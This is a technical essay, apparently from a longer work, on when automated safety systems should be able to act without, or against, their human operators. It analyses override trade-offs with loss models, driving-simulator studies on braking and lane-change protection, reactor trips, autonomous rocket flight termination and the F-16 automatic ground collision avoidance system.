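In this example, about 91% of the interventions that matter are false, but automatic braking is still worthwhile. If drivers could correct 30% of the false brakings, an override would be useful as long as they cancelled no more than about 3% of the necessary ones. However, Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, considers it unrealistic to expect drivers to notice, judge and correct a braking error within the few seconds that automatic braking lasts. If they corrected only 1% of the false brakings, the limit on cancelled necessary ones would fall to about 0.1%.

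A very short intervention also leaves the driver little time to cancel correct braking on purpose. Most wrong cancellations would then be accidental, as when a startled driver presses the accelerator. If the designer can prevent those, r and s will both be close to zero, and the override will hardly affect the number of crashes.

### Stopping a dangerous lane change

In Inagaki and Sheridan's other example, the driver is about to move into a lane where a faster car is approaching from behind. The computer works in the opposite order, first looking for signs that the driver intends to change lanes, such as more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checking the traffic. If it judges the move dangerous, it can give a warning or apply soft or hard protection. Soft protection makes the steering wheel stiffer, but the driver can overcome this with more force. Under hard protection, the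 computer ignores the driver's steering for a while.

Let a be the chance that the computer detects the driver's intention. The chances of preventing a collision are

- with a warning: a × d × P(driver gives up after the warning)
- with soft protection: a × d × P(driver gives up on feeling the resistance)
- with hard protection: a × d

Hard protection is therefore at least as good as the alternatives when the lane change is dangerous, even if the computer makes mistakes, because the probability that a driver gives up the lane change cannot exceed 1. In the model, whether soft protection is better than a warning depends on how many drivers give up under each.

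When the lane change is safe, the computer wrongly intervenes with probability a × f under all three designs. A warning then annoys the driver, soft protection makes the driver push harder, and hard protection prevents the lane change. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that f can be made very small, because engineers tend to prefer false alarms to misses and drivers disagree about how large a gap is safe.

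They give no losses for these outcomes, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a is 90%, d is 95% and f is 2%, and that 60% of drivers give up after a warning and 80% after soft protection. A collision has a loss of 100. A false warning has a loss of 0.2, false soft protection 1 and false hard protection 5, which allows for a few cases in which the driver urgently needed to change lanes. The total losses over 10,000 intended lane changes are:

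| Lane changes that would cause a collision | No help | Warning | Soft protection | Hard protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 4,906 | 3,338 | 2,341 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 523 | 496 | 1,044 |
| 1 | 100 | 85 | 212 | 914 |

Each form of help has the lowest loss in one of the three rows. Hard protection prevents the most collisions in every row, but when danger is rare, its false interventions make it worse than no help.

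In a 2018 article in Japanese, Inagaki describes a situation in which false hard protection could be disastrous. A tanker full of petrol brakes suddenly, and the car behind is too close to stop. The driver swerves towards the next lane, but the computer has detected a car there and locks the steering. The startled driver turns the wheel harder but hits the tanker. With soft protection, the driver could have forced the wheel round and risked a less serious collision with the car in the next lane.

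Inagaki argues that the right protection depends on whether the machine can determine what the driver intends. A driver who changes lanes in front of another car may not have seen it, may think it is far enough away, or may be avoiding something worse. Since the computer cannot determine which, he considers soft protection safer, although he accepts that some mistaken drivers will then crash. But a driver who stamps on the accelerator in a car park almost certainly meant to brake, so he considers hard protection acceptable there. Soft protection would be a poor choice in that case, because a driver who thinks the accelerator is the brake will press harder when the car does not stop, and pressing harder would override the machine.

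Muslim and Itoh, in *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, compared soft and hard protection in a driving simulator. When the computer could detect every hazard, drivers crashed in 27 of 40 trials without help, 10 of 40 with soft protection and none of 40 with hard protection. In an earlier experiment, the computer could not detect some hazards, including a fast car approaching from behind, and hard protection showed no advantage over soft. Drivers crashed in 39 of 96 trials with soft protection and 43 of 96 with hard protection.

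The 10 crashes with soft protection suggest an s of about 25%, if each counts as a correct intervention that the driver defeated. With equal losses, the override would be worth keeping only if the machine were wrong in more than 20% of its interventions, even if drivers corrected every error. The simulator hid the blind spot from the drivers, though, so s may be lower on a real road. *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008), another simulator study, concluded that drivers who reason wrongly under uncertainty can make soft protection less effective. *Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai) reports that drivers' willingness to accept such help also varies with the situation.

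### When the computer's errors are linked

Inagaki and Sheridan multiply the computer's probabilities because they assume its judgements of the traffic and of the driver fail independently. This is plausible for braking, where radar might track the car ahead while a switch detects whether the driver is pressing the brake pedal. It is less plausible for lane changes if cameras monitor the driver's eyes and the road, since low sun or a software fault could affect both judgements.

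The independence assumption hardly matters for preventing accidents if both judgements are reliable. With d at 95% and n at 99%, the chance that both are right is 94.05% if the errors are independent, and between 94% and 95% however closely the errors are linked.

The assumption matters much more when an intervention requires two errors. If the driver has no intention of changing lanes and the traffic is safe, the computer intervenes only if it misjudges both. Inagaki and Sheridan call this possibility negligible, given independence. With error rates of p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between the errors, the chance of both is

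p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

If the computer wrongly detects an intention 5% of the time and danger 2% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will make both at once 0.1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.6, it will make both 1.9% of the time, or 19 times as often. This may do little harm, because a driver who is not turning the wheel may not notice the protection unless an alert sounds.

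Linked errors are more dangerous if a designer justifies hard protection by letting the machine act only when two detectors agree. If each detector gives a false alarm 2% of the time, both will do so together 0.04% of the time if their errors are independent, but about 1.2% of the time if the errors have a correlation of 0.6. A designer who assumed independence would underestimate false interventions by a factor of 30 and might remove an override that drivers needed.

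A correlation of 0.6 is plausible. Gottschalk and colleagues found a similar correlation between the errors of neural networks on small image-recognition tasks, even when the networks had different designs and training data. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it also made the individual networks less accurate. These networks all did the same task, so the correlation between the errors of a traffic monitor and a driver monitor could be lower.

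A designer can test for linked errors by causing faults deliberately. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) point out that sensors may not degrade independently when there are software, calibration or combined faults. Their free software adds 94 kinds of fault, at four levels of severity, to recorded camera, radar and laser-scanner data. Testers could apply related faults to several sensors at once and count how often the computer's judgements fail together. They would need a separate method for the sensors that watch the driver.

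### Designs between a free override and exclusion

Inagaki and Sheridan recommend that machines be able to take authority and that people be able to take it back. A designer can limit when and how people use this override without removing it.

**A short veto period** is level 6 on the automation scale. It is most useful when an action cannot be undone once begun, but it also delays every correct action. Suppose q is 5%, r is 30%, s is 0.5%, and G and H are both 100. The veto saves 1.5 units on average and loses about 0.5. If a two-second wait also makes 2% of correct actions too late, at a loss of 100 each, the veto loses a further 1.9 units and does more harm than good. If the operator could safely interrupt the action, the machine should start at once and let the operator cancel it. For cars, Inagaki proposes that the computer first alert the driver, then act if the problem continues or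 little time remains.

**An override can require deliberate effort**, such as a hard push or two separate movements. This reduces accidental cancellations from unintended movements like the first officer's at Gatwick, but it also makes some useful corrections come too late. With a q of 1% and equal losses, an override with an r of 30% and an s of 1% does more harm than good. If the extra effort reduced r to 20% and s to 0.1%, the override would become worthwhile. Requiring effort is less effective against an operator who is confident but wrong. In Muslim and Itoh's experiments, soft protection raised the steering wheel's resistance from about 1 to 9.6 newton-metres, and some drivers still steered into a collision.

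The effort needed to override the system can also vary with what the operator can see. Muslim and Itoh tested an adaptive system that stiffened the wheel by different amounts for hazards the driver could see, and took over the steering only for a car in the blind spot. Drivers crashed in 5 of 40 trials, between the figures for soft and hard protection. With so few trials, the difference between 5 and 10 crashes could be due to chance, but it is sensible to exclude drivers only when they lack the information to correct the system.

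The designer may have to exclude the operator for only a few seconds, because operators may need time to understand what the machine has done, and r can be low at first and rise later. If q is 1%, the losses are equal and r is 5% during the first two seconds, the override should be unavailable then if s is above 0.05%. If r reaches 60% after ten seconds, the threshold for s rises to 0.6%. An s of 0.3% is between these thresholds, so the designer should exclude the operator at first and restore the override later. A time limit also reduces the damage from a persistent fault, such as a broken sensor that keeps applying a car's brakes on a motorway, but the designer has to prevent the same fault from starting a new exclusion as soon as the old one ends.

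**Permission to disable the function beforehand.** An operator who knows that a sensor is broken, or that an unusual manoeuvre is coming, can switch the function off. Doing so makes sense only if the machine's actions would do more harm than good. With equal losses, this means that q is above 50%. Operators may also disable a useful function because its false alarms annoy them, and then lack its protection in a real emergency. The designer can reduce this risk by making the system show clearly that the function is off and switch it back on at the next start.

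**Reset afterwards.** The operator cannot interrupt the machine but can restart the operation once it has finished. A quick restart reduces the loss from a false action, which lowers G and weakens the case for an override. Suppose 20% of a plant's automatic shutdowns are false, operators would cancel half of the false ones, and cancelling a necessary shutdown would cause a loss of 1,000 units. If a false shutdown causes a loss of 50 units, the override is worth keeping as long as s is below 0.6%. If a faster restart cuts that loss to 2 units, the limit falls to 0.025%, which makes excluding the operator much easier to justify.

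Letting the operator reset the system after a shutdown is suitable only if the shutdown leaves it in a safe state from which it can restart. An aircraft that abandons takeoff at low speed can usually taxi back and try again, but one that has run off the runway cannot. Operators can also restart the system while the danger that caused the shutdown is still present, especially if earlier shutdowns were false alarms. The designer might therefore block a restart while the sensors still detect danger, but then a broken sensor could keep a safe plant shut down until someone repairs or bypasses it.

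## Testing the allocation with people

The calculations so far depend on how many people respond in time, obey a warning or cancel a correct action. Experiments can measure these numbers. They can also show whether people will accept a machine that takes over from them, a factor the models leave out.

### Better displays or a change of authority

In the 1999 experiment by Inagaki and colleagues, "Go" and "Abort" messages worked better than "Engine failure". But Inagaki reports that people's decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority passed between person and machine. A better display alone therefore does not justify leaving authority with the pilot throughout the takeoff.

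Accuracy is only a partial test of the model, because the model weights each error by its loss. Suppose one design leads to 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, all unnecessary low-speed stops, and another leads to five, all overruns. The second is more accurate, but with the earlier losses of 1 for an unnecessary stop and 100 for an overrun, its total loss is 500, compared with 20 for the first.

"Go" and "Abort" messages go out of date quickly. If an engine fails one second before V1, the display may show "Abort" and then change to "Go" before the pilot has moved the throttles. The pilot may then wonder whether the machine is faulty. Inagaki and colleagues call such advice "time-fragile" and argue that it may affect the pilot's trust in the machine and self-confidence. They proposed and tested a display that shows the time limit on the advice.

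NASA had already developed a display that could help with this problem. It gave explicit go/no-go advice and continually predicted where on the runway the aircraft could stop (Flight Safety Foundation, 1994). Pilots who can see that point approaching the end of the runway should be less surprised when the advice changes. The prediction also accounts for the aircraft's position, unlike a rule based on speed alone. As of 1994, nobody had implemented and tested a takeoff monitoring system on commercial transport aircraft.

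### Trust in a machine that can take over

The takeoff model uses fixed proportions of pilots who believe an alert, dismiss it or hesitate. In practice, these proportions probably depend on how the machine has behaved before.

Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, had people rate their trust in automation that could take over decisions when time was short. Trust was higher when the automation was more reliable. It fell when the automation made a mistake, and also when the automation was right but the person disagreed with it. The last effect matters for the override condition because an operator who wrongly thinks the machine has made a mistake may be more likely to cancel its next correct action. In that case, s would rise with use even though the machine had become no less reliable.

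Itoh and colleagues also looked at safety actions that people could not stop. These actions did not reduce trust when the automation was completely reliable, but trust tended to fall when it was highly, though not perfectly, reliable. Real safety systems are not perfectly reliable either, so a trial with a perfect machine may overestimate how well people will accept being unable to stop the system.

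People's trust in a system depends on the timing of its mistakes as well as their number. Itoh's 1999 project report in KAKEN says that consecutive malfunctions reduced trust, while the same number spread out reduced it only a little. Itoh and colleagues' 1999 paper modelled trust as a "first-order lag", meaning that it moves gradually towards a new level after each event. An example with invented figures shows how this could produce the KAKEN result. Suppose trust starts at 10, loses 20% of its value after each mistake and recovers 20% of the gap back to 10 after each correct action. Five mistakes in a row would reduce trust to 3.3, but with ten correct actions between mistakes it would never fall below 7.8.

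Loss of trust can also slow people down. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka found in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems* that false alarms reduced drivers' trust in a warning system and made them brake later. A designer who makes an alarm more sensitive to give drivers more time may lose some of that time, because F depends partly on the false-alarm rate. The simple condition for giving the machine the decision treats F and the false-alarm rate as separate.

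### Braking for drivers and blocking their steering

*Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) compared warnings with automatic action in a moving driving simulator. Ten students aged 21 to 24, all regular drivers, drove at about 80 km/h on a motorway with two lanes in each direction. Every three seconds they had to answer a simple sum aloud, to make them less aware of the traffic.

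In one situation, roadworks closed the driver's lane while a faster car was approaching in the blind spot of the lane alongside. The computer either gave a spoken warning when the driver began to steer across or cancelled the steering, which is a form of hard protection. In another, a fast car cut in and braked sharply, and the computer either gave a warning or applied the brakes. Each driver met each situation twice with each kind of help and twice with none. The drivers crashed in this many trials:

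| Situation | No help | Warning | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes in front of a faster car | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Another car cuts in and brakes | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

For the lane change, the warning and automatic steering were both significantly better than no help. When the other car cut in, only automatic braking was significantly better than no help. Drivers rated the lane-change warning and automatic steering as equally effective, but they accepted the warning significantly more readily. Their ratings of the braking warning and automatic braking did not differ. Inagaki and Itoh therefore preferred the warning for lane changes and automatic braking when a car cut in, and concluded that the level of automation should depend on the situation.

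The crash figures alone are weak support for that conclusion. Across both situations, drivers crashed in three of 40 trials with warnings and three of 40 with automatic action. The differences within each situation are small enough to be chance. All the drivers did the trials without help first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The comparison between warnings and automatic action is fairer, because each came first for half the drivers.

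The results still give rough values for Inagaki and Sheridan's model. If the warnings account for the whole improvement, they prevented five of seven crashes when a car cut in, or 71%. This is close to the 70% assumed for w in the earlier braking example, although with so few crashes the match could be luck. On the same assumption, the warnings prevented 12 of 13 lane-change crashes, or 92%, whereas the earlier example assumed that only 60% of drivers would give up the lane change after a warning.

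If 92% of drivers really obey the warning, hard protection can prevent few extra crashes. Assuming all drivers left the warning on, hard protection would prevent more crashes than the warning only if fewer than 8% of drivers switched it off. Drivers' acceptance can therefore affect safety as well as comfort.

In further simulator studies published in 2007 and 2008, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai found a clearer advantage for automatic action. Inagaki and Sheridan report that warnings were less effective at preventing accidents in both situations when drivers ignored them. Drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept hard protection against a lane change, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but may be reluctant to accept one that stops them doing what they want.

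They offer this as a conjecture, and another possible explanation is what the drivers could see. In the 2006 experiment, drivers could see the car that cut in but not the faster car in their blind spot, so they had an obvious reason for the automatic braking but none for the apparent steering failure. *Safety and Peace of Mind in Human-Machine Collaborations* (Inagaki, 2010) notes that people who cannot check a danger detected by a machine may feel anxious or distrust the machine. *Driver Behavior Monitoring. Part I. Application to Adaptive Automation Implementation* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) describes preliminary simulator experiments in which automatic safety control greatly reduced accidents, but drivers did not always appreciate it when they didn't understand what it was meant to do.

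An experiment could separate the two explanations by having the computer also block a lane change towards a car in plain view and brake for a hazard hidden behind a lorry. If drivers objected only when they could not see why the computer intervened, a better display might solve the problem. If they objected to being stopped even when the danger was obvious, the designer might have to use soft protection. The 2006 papers suggest trying both soft protection and level 6.5, at which the machine announces its action as it carries it out.

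### What a perfect computer leaves untested

In the 2007 and 2008 studies, the simulated computer never misjudged the traffic or the driver. This makes the comparison between warnings and automatic action easier to interpret, but with q at zero, an override has no errors to correct and can only do harm. The studies therefore could not measure r, the chance that a driver corrects a wrong intervention, or the damage such an intervention does.

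They also could not show how drivers behave after several false interventions. Some drivers might begin to fight the steering even when the computer was right, which would raise s. Others might switch the function off. Muslim and Itoh's simulator experiment covered some of this gap by testing hazards that the computer could not detect, but the effect of false interventions is a separate question.

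Even a machine that makes good decisions may do some harm by taking over without asking. In a laboratory study by Hilburn and colleagues (1993), which Inagaki summarises, people did slightly worse when the computer switched on automation by itself than when it first asked for approval. But they were doing several tasks at once, and the result may not apply to a single emergency in which asking would use up the available time.

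### Designing a test

A test should measure what people do when they are not expecting an emergency, but each person can be properly surprised only once. In *A Study of Decision Making and Performance in Rejected Takeoffs* (1992), 24 Boeing instructors and 24 airline pilots faced eight situations in a Boeing 737 simulator, each requiring a go/no-go decision near V1. The experimenters balanced the order of the situations so that learning would not favour any one of them. This was a good way to compare them, but the pilots must have known by the second or third what kind of test it was.

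If each situation came first equally often, only six pilots faced each one before the others. Even if all six had responded in time, the true proportion of late pilots could have been as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. To estimate F, a designer needs many people who each face one unexpected event, preferably during a session they believe has another purpose. Because nobody can be surprised in the same way twice, a separate group should test each design.

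Participants also need realistic experience of the machine before the event. Inagaki points out that people learn to trust everyday automation, such as cruise control, by watching it work repeatedly, but they seldom see an emergency system act. He cites Itoh's work on automatic braking, which indicates that trust develops differently depending on how often a function acts. A simulator session with a dozen emergency stops an hour may therefore produce a level of trust that no driver would have on the road.

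No experiment can reproduce the true frequency of such events. If one takeoff in 3,000 is rejected, a pilot doing ten simulated takeoffs an hour would meet one every 300 hours on average. A designer can at least keep the proportion of false alarms realistic. In the earlier braking example, about ten interventions in 11 were false, so drivers who met only true ones in the simulator would learn to accept interventions that would usually be false on the road.

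The pattern of errors should also be realistic, given Itoh's finding about consecutive malfunctions. A damaged sensor may cause five false alarms in a row, while electrical noise may cause five spread over months. Experimenters can ask participants to rate their trust. They can also record how long participants think before acting and how often they hand a task to the machine, both of which can serve as objective measures of trust, according to Itoh's report in KAKEN.

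The necessary number of participants depends on how close F is to the value at which the decision changes. In the earlier example, the machine should decide if F is below 89.5%. For an 80% chance of showing this at the usual 5% significance level, a designer would need roughly:

| True value of F | People needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 100 |
| 85% | 400 |
| 87% | 1,250 |

The test in the last row is probably not worth the expense, because a wrong choice so close to the threshold does little harm. A designer could start with about 100 people and recruit more only if the result is unclear and the losses are large, as long as the analysis accounts for checking the data partway through.

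Testing an override takes two more groups, one that experiences a correct intervention and one that experiences a false one. Suppose each has 200 drivers. If 60 drivers correct the false intervention, r is probably between 24% and 37%, which is precise enough for most purposes. It is harder to establish s. If ten drivers cancel the correct intervention, s is almost certainly above 2%, and under the 0.3% limit from the earlier example the override clearly does harm. But if none of them cancels it, s could still be as high as 1.5%, five times the limit. A trial of this size therefore cannot show that an override is harmless, and the designer would have to keep counting wrong cancellations after the system enters service.

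## What reactors, rockets, aircraft and cars allow the operator to do

Machines already make go/no-go decisions in reactors, rockets, fighter aircraft and cars. Their designers have given operators anything from an unrestricted override to none at all. The table compares five of these systems with an airliner's takeoff, where the pilot still decides.

| System | Trigger | Time available | Operator's power before | Operator's power during | Operator's power after | Record |
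|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor trip | Sensor readings pass a set limit | Often seconds | Can bypass some trips in permitted conditions | Can start a trip but not stop one | Can reset and restart | Failed twice at Salem in 1983; operators tripped the reactor by hand |
| Autonomous flight termination | Rocket breaks a rule loaded before launch | Seconds | Sets the rules; can hold the launch | None | None | In use on Falcon 9 since 2017 |
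| F-16 ground collision avoidance | Recovery is about to become impossible | A few seconds | Can switch it off | Can override | Gets control back automatically | 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved, by the maker's count |
| Emergency braking in cars | Collision is imminent | About a second | Can switch it off in some cars | Can usually override | Drives on | About half of rear-end crashes prevented in one US study |
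| Emergency autoland | Passenger presses a button, or pilot does not respond | Minutes | Can fly normally | Can disconnect it | Aircraft is on the runway | Landed an aircraft in a real emergency in 2025 |
| Airliner takeoff | Pilot decides, with the help of alerts | One or two seconds near V1 | Calculates V1 and arms the brakes | Has full authority | Depends on the runway left | No automatic aborts known |

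### How a machine finds the last moment

Most of these machines time their intervention by working back from the last moment at which action can succeed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes such designs in general terms. A monitor watches the system, and a backup controller takes over when necessary, whether a person or a computer normally controls it.

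Their account separates states that are still within the safety limits from states in which the system can stay within them. A car that has not yet hit a wall is within the limits, but it may be going too fast to stop. If it is a distance d from the wall, has speed v and can brake at a rate b, it can still stop only if

v² ≤ 2 × b × d

The car in the earlier example reaches this boundary 75 metres from the obstacle. If it starts braking at 60 metres, it will hit the obstacle at about 13 metres a second.

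A machine that waits until just before the boundary to intervene relies on a model of the brakes and the road. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee based on a model fails if the real system differs significantly from the model. Designers therefore need some margin, which makes the machine act earlier and increases the number of unnecessary interventions.

Hobbs and colleagues also distinguish "latched" systems, which keep control until they meet a set condition for release, from "unlatched" ones, which return control as soon as the state is safe. This choice is separate from whether a pilot can override the system, so a latched system might still let a pilot interrupt it.

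### Reactor trips

A reactor trip, or scram, is an emergency shutdown of the nuclear chain reaction. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. Several sensors measure each important quantity, such as pressure. When enough of them, usually at least two, read past a set limit, the protection system opens circuit breakers that cut power to the magnets, and the rods fall into the core within a few seconds.

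Under US nuclear standards, a protective action must run to completion once it has begun. NRC (1999) quotes a 1971 IEEE standard that defines a protective function as sensing a condition, processing the signal, and starting and completing the action. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's 1973 guide, *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions*, applies the same rule to actions that operators start by hand. The IEEE later withdrew the 1971 standard, but US regulations incorporate both it and its 1991 successor, according to a draft NRC review plan.

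The rule prevents half-finished actions. Suppose a pressure reading crosses the limit, a valve begins to open, and the reading then drops back for a moment. Without the rule, the valve might stop halfway. Under the 1991 standard, the system returns to normal only after the operator deliberately acts, but designers may also let operators deliberately intervene while an action is under way. The rods fall too quickly for anyone to intervene, but emergency cooling may run for hours. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators who had misread the state of the reactor cut back cooling water that had started automatically.

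Operators can always start a trip but cannot stop one. Under the 1973 guide, no single failure in the manual, automatic or shared equipment should prevent a protective action from starting, and the manual control should depend on as little equipment as possible.

According to NRC's *Issue 75*, operators at the Salem plant in New Jersey used this manual control to trip the reactor on 22 and 25 February 1983, after both trip breakers failed to open automatically each time. The NRC attributed the failures to excessive wear caused by improper maintenance of the relays that received the trip signal. The manual switch worked because it also operated a separate device inside the breakers.

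The NRC staff's review assumed that automatic controls fail once in 10,000 attempts and operators once in 100. If these failures were independent, the controls and the operators would both fail only once in a million attempts. Engineers have to check whether failures are independent. At Salem, the two breakers failed together after the same poor maintenance, so a second breaker of the same kind added less protection than the operators' separate control did.

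The nuclear industry itself makes the argument about time. According to GlobalSpec, the American standard on response times helps determine whether operators may perform an action or it must be automatic, which is the reasoning behind the 30-minute rule. A trip also meets the condition for removing an override, though this is an inference. By the time an operator recognises a false trip, the rods are already in the core, so G, the gain from cancelling it, is close to zero. H, the loss from cancelling a necessary shutdown, could be a damaged core.

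### Rockets that destroy themselves

A launch company has to be able to stop a rocket that is heading towards people. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground watched the tracking data and decided whether to send a radio command to shut down the engines or set off explosive charges. In autonomous flight termination, a computer on the rocket makes that decision.

Safety staff write the rules before launch. For example, they may draw boundaries that the rocket's debris must not cross and limit how long the computer may go without valid position data. During the flight, the computer uses satellite navigation and motion sensors to keep calculating where the rocket would fall if its engines stopped. If the result breaks a rule, the computer ends the flight.

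The predicted landing point can move across the map much faster than the rocket does. Suppose the landing point is moving at 3 kilometres a second. If tracking, judgement and the radio command take four seconds together, it moves 12 kilometres in that time. If a computer took 0.2 seconds, it would move only 600 metres. With an officer in control, the safety staff would have to draw the boundary more than 11 kilometres further from the people it protects than they would with the computer, and might destroy some rockets that would have stayed on a safe course.

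A fault that does not affect the rocket can also mislead an officer on the ground. On the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron in 2017, ground equipment lost contact with the rocket and officials ended the flight, as their procedures required. The company later reported that the rocket had been on its planned course and that a contractor had set up the equipment incorrectly. The officials in effect followed a safety-preservation policy by stopping the flight when they could no longer show that it was safe. An onboard computer can follow the same policy without relying on the radio link, but a fault in its own sensors could also cause it to end a flight needlessly.

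In a fully autonomous design, nobody can veto or reverse the system's decision. The operator only sets the rules and decides whether to launch. US launch regulations require the most critical flight safety systems to have a design reliability of 99.9%, at 95% confidence. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3,000 tests without a failure, so companies have to rely heavily on analysis and tests of individual parts.

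In February 2017, SpaceX first flew a Falcon 9 with an autonomous system as the main means of terminating the flight. When its much larger Starship went out of control on its first full test flight in 2023, the system fired its charges, but the vehicle broke up only after what the company called an unexpected delay. The decision came in time, but the charges took longer to work than estimated. If designers underestimate how long the equipment takes to act, they will overestimate the time available for the decision.

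Flight termination appears to meet the conditions both for letting the machine decide and for excluding the operator, though this too is an inference. A late decision could kill people on the ground, and an officer who sees only data sent from the rocket has no information that the rocket's computer lacks. An independent radar would weaken the case for excluding the officer, because it might show that the rocket's navigation was wrong. Without one, the designer needs independent sensors on board.

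For spacecraft with people on board, NASA's *HR-39* requires systems to be able to perform, without help from Earth, any function whose loss would be catastrophic. It cites the possibilities that communication may fail and that the crew may be incapacitated. The systems must therefore be able to act alone, but the requirement does not forbid a crew from overriding them.

### The F-16's automatic recovery

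In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 went into a dive. Hobbs and colleagues report that it fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. An altitude warning sounded just before 11,000 feet, and a command to pull up followed at around 8,000. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

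The aircraft was descending at more than 900 feet a second on average, so the two warnings came about three seconds apart. A conscious pilot might have responded in that time, but this pilot was unconscious.

The system uses satellite positioning and a stored terrain map to predict the aircraft's path. According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, it prompts the pilot to avoid the ground and takes control if the pilot does nothing. It then rolls the aircraft upright, begins a climb at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path. Because the pilot can prevent the takeover by acting first, Inagaki places the design at level 6 on the automation scale.

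The pilot also keeps some control after that point. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* confirms that there is an override, and Hobbs and colleagues list requirements that the pilot be able to interrupt the manoeuvre, start it or switch the system off. According to Lockheed Martin, the student in the 2016 dive regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder. A design that ignored the pilot's controls until the manoeuvre ended would have prevented the student from adding to the recovery.

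#### Why preventing a crash comes third

The designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid interfering with the pilot's work, and to prevent collisions. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL project's guide to open-source versions, explains why preventing collisions comes last. If the system can't verify which way up the aircraft is, a recovery might pull the aircraft into the ground, so the system does nothing. If the system often interrupts normal flying, pilots will turn it off and lose its protection.

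This is a fault-warning policy, in which the aircraft carries on unless the evidence shows danger. The designers accept some misses to keep q, the chance that the machine's action is wrong, very low. Waiting until the last instant also keeps q low, because a fighter pilot may dive towards the ground on purpose to attack a target, and an early trigger would interrupt many safe manoeuvres.

A fighter can wait longer than most aircraft because it can pull up sharply and climb steeply. According to the FAA VAIL project, slower aircraft with less power may have to turn away from high ground instead. The system therefore has to compare at least three escapes (a straight climb and climbing turns to the left and right) and act while at least one will still work.

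#### The record

The US Air Force almost did not adopt this system. Engineers had it working by the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of a study of accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the study had not related the accidents to hours flown, so he worked out the rates himself. He told Airman Magazine that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from pilots who reacted too slowly to avoid the ground or were incapacitated. He came close to stating the simple condition explicitly, that people were dying because they could not respond in time.

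The final tests included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If each had been an independent trial under realistic conditions, the true failure rate would be below about 0.18%, at 95% confidence. But they took place on only 103 flights, and recoveries on the same flight shared an aircraft and equipment, so they are weaker evidence than 1,670 separate emergencies would be.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. The Air Force had predicted it would save 10 lives over the remaining service life of its F-16s. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* also lists three F-22s saved, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. As of May 2026, the Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the F-16 system, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision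 avoidance system* (2026).

The strongest cases are those where the pilot was unconscious. Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots lives* describes two over Nevada, six months apart, in which the system took control at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. The pilots had practically no chance of responding in time, so almost any working machine would have had a lower expected loss than they did. It is harder to know whether a conscious pilot would have recovered without help.

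Whether pilots should be able to override the system depends on how often they would cancel a necessary recovery, which the number of saves does not show. Suppose one automatic recovery in 100 is wrong, pilots correct half of the wrong ones, and a wrong recovery is a tenth as bad as a crash. The override then does more harm than good if pilots cancel more than about 0.05% of the necessary recoveries. A disoriented pilot may cancel one because he is convinced that the machine is wrong, though an unconscious pilot will not. It is therefore plausible but unproven that the override reduces the expected loss.

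### Adapting the system for light aircraft

LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, propose a way to approve a similar system for small civil aircraft. They say explicitly that avoiding the ground some of the time is not enough if a pilot would have succeeded more often. The FAA sponsored the report, but it is not FAA policy.

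The formal requirement they derive from this is badly worded. Under it, the machine's chance of success must exceed an average pilot's chance of a catastrophe with the same time remaining. If the pilot would crash in 10% of cases, a machine that avoided the ground in only 20% would meet the requirement, although it would crash in the other 80%. The requirement should compare the two chances of crashing, as their numerical example does. If the system takes over at a point where one flight in 1,000 would hit the ground, it has to fail less than once in 1,000 times.

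Their measure of overall benefit is the "risk ratio", the risk of a collision with the system divided by the risk without it. Suppose a fleet would have 100 collisions without the system. With it, 10 happen in conditions it was not designed for, 5 because a recovery fails, and the system itself causes 2. The risk ratio is 17/100, or 0.17. A ratio below 1 means fewer collisions. But the measure leaves out the annoyance and distraction of unnecessary recoveries, so a low ratio does not prove that pilots will keep the system switched on.

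LeClair and colleagues insist that the pilot must be able to disconnect the system and fly manually at once, because it may occasionally act in error. This ability matters because their proposed limits would allow errors that create a risk of collision up to once in 100,000 flight hours in cruise, and ten times as often near airports. For comparison, the FAA's 2019 baseline for all fatal accidents in US general aviation was 0.98 per 100,000 hours.

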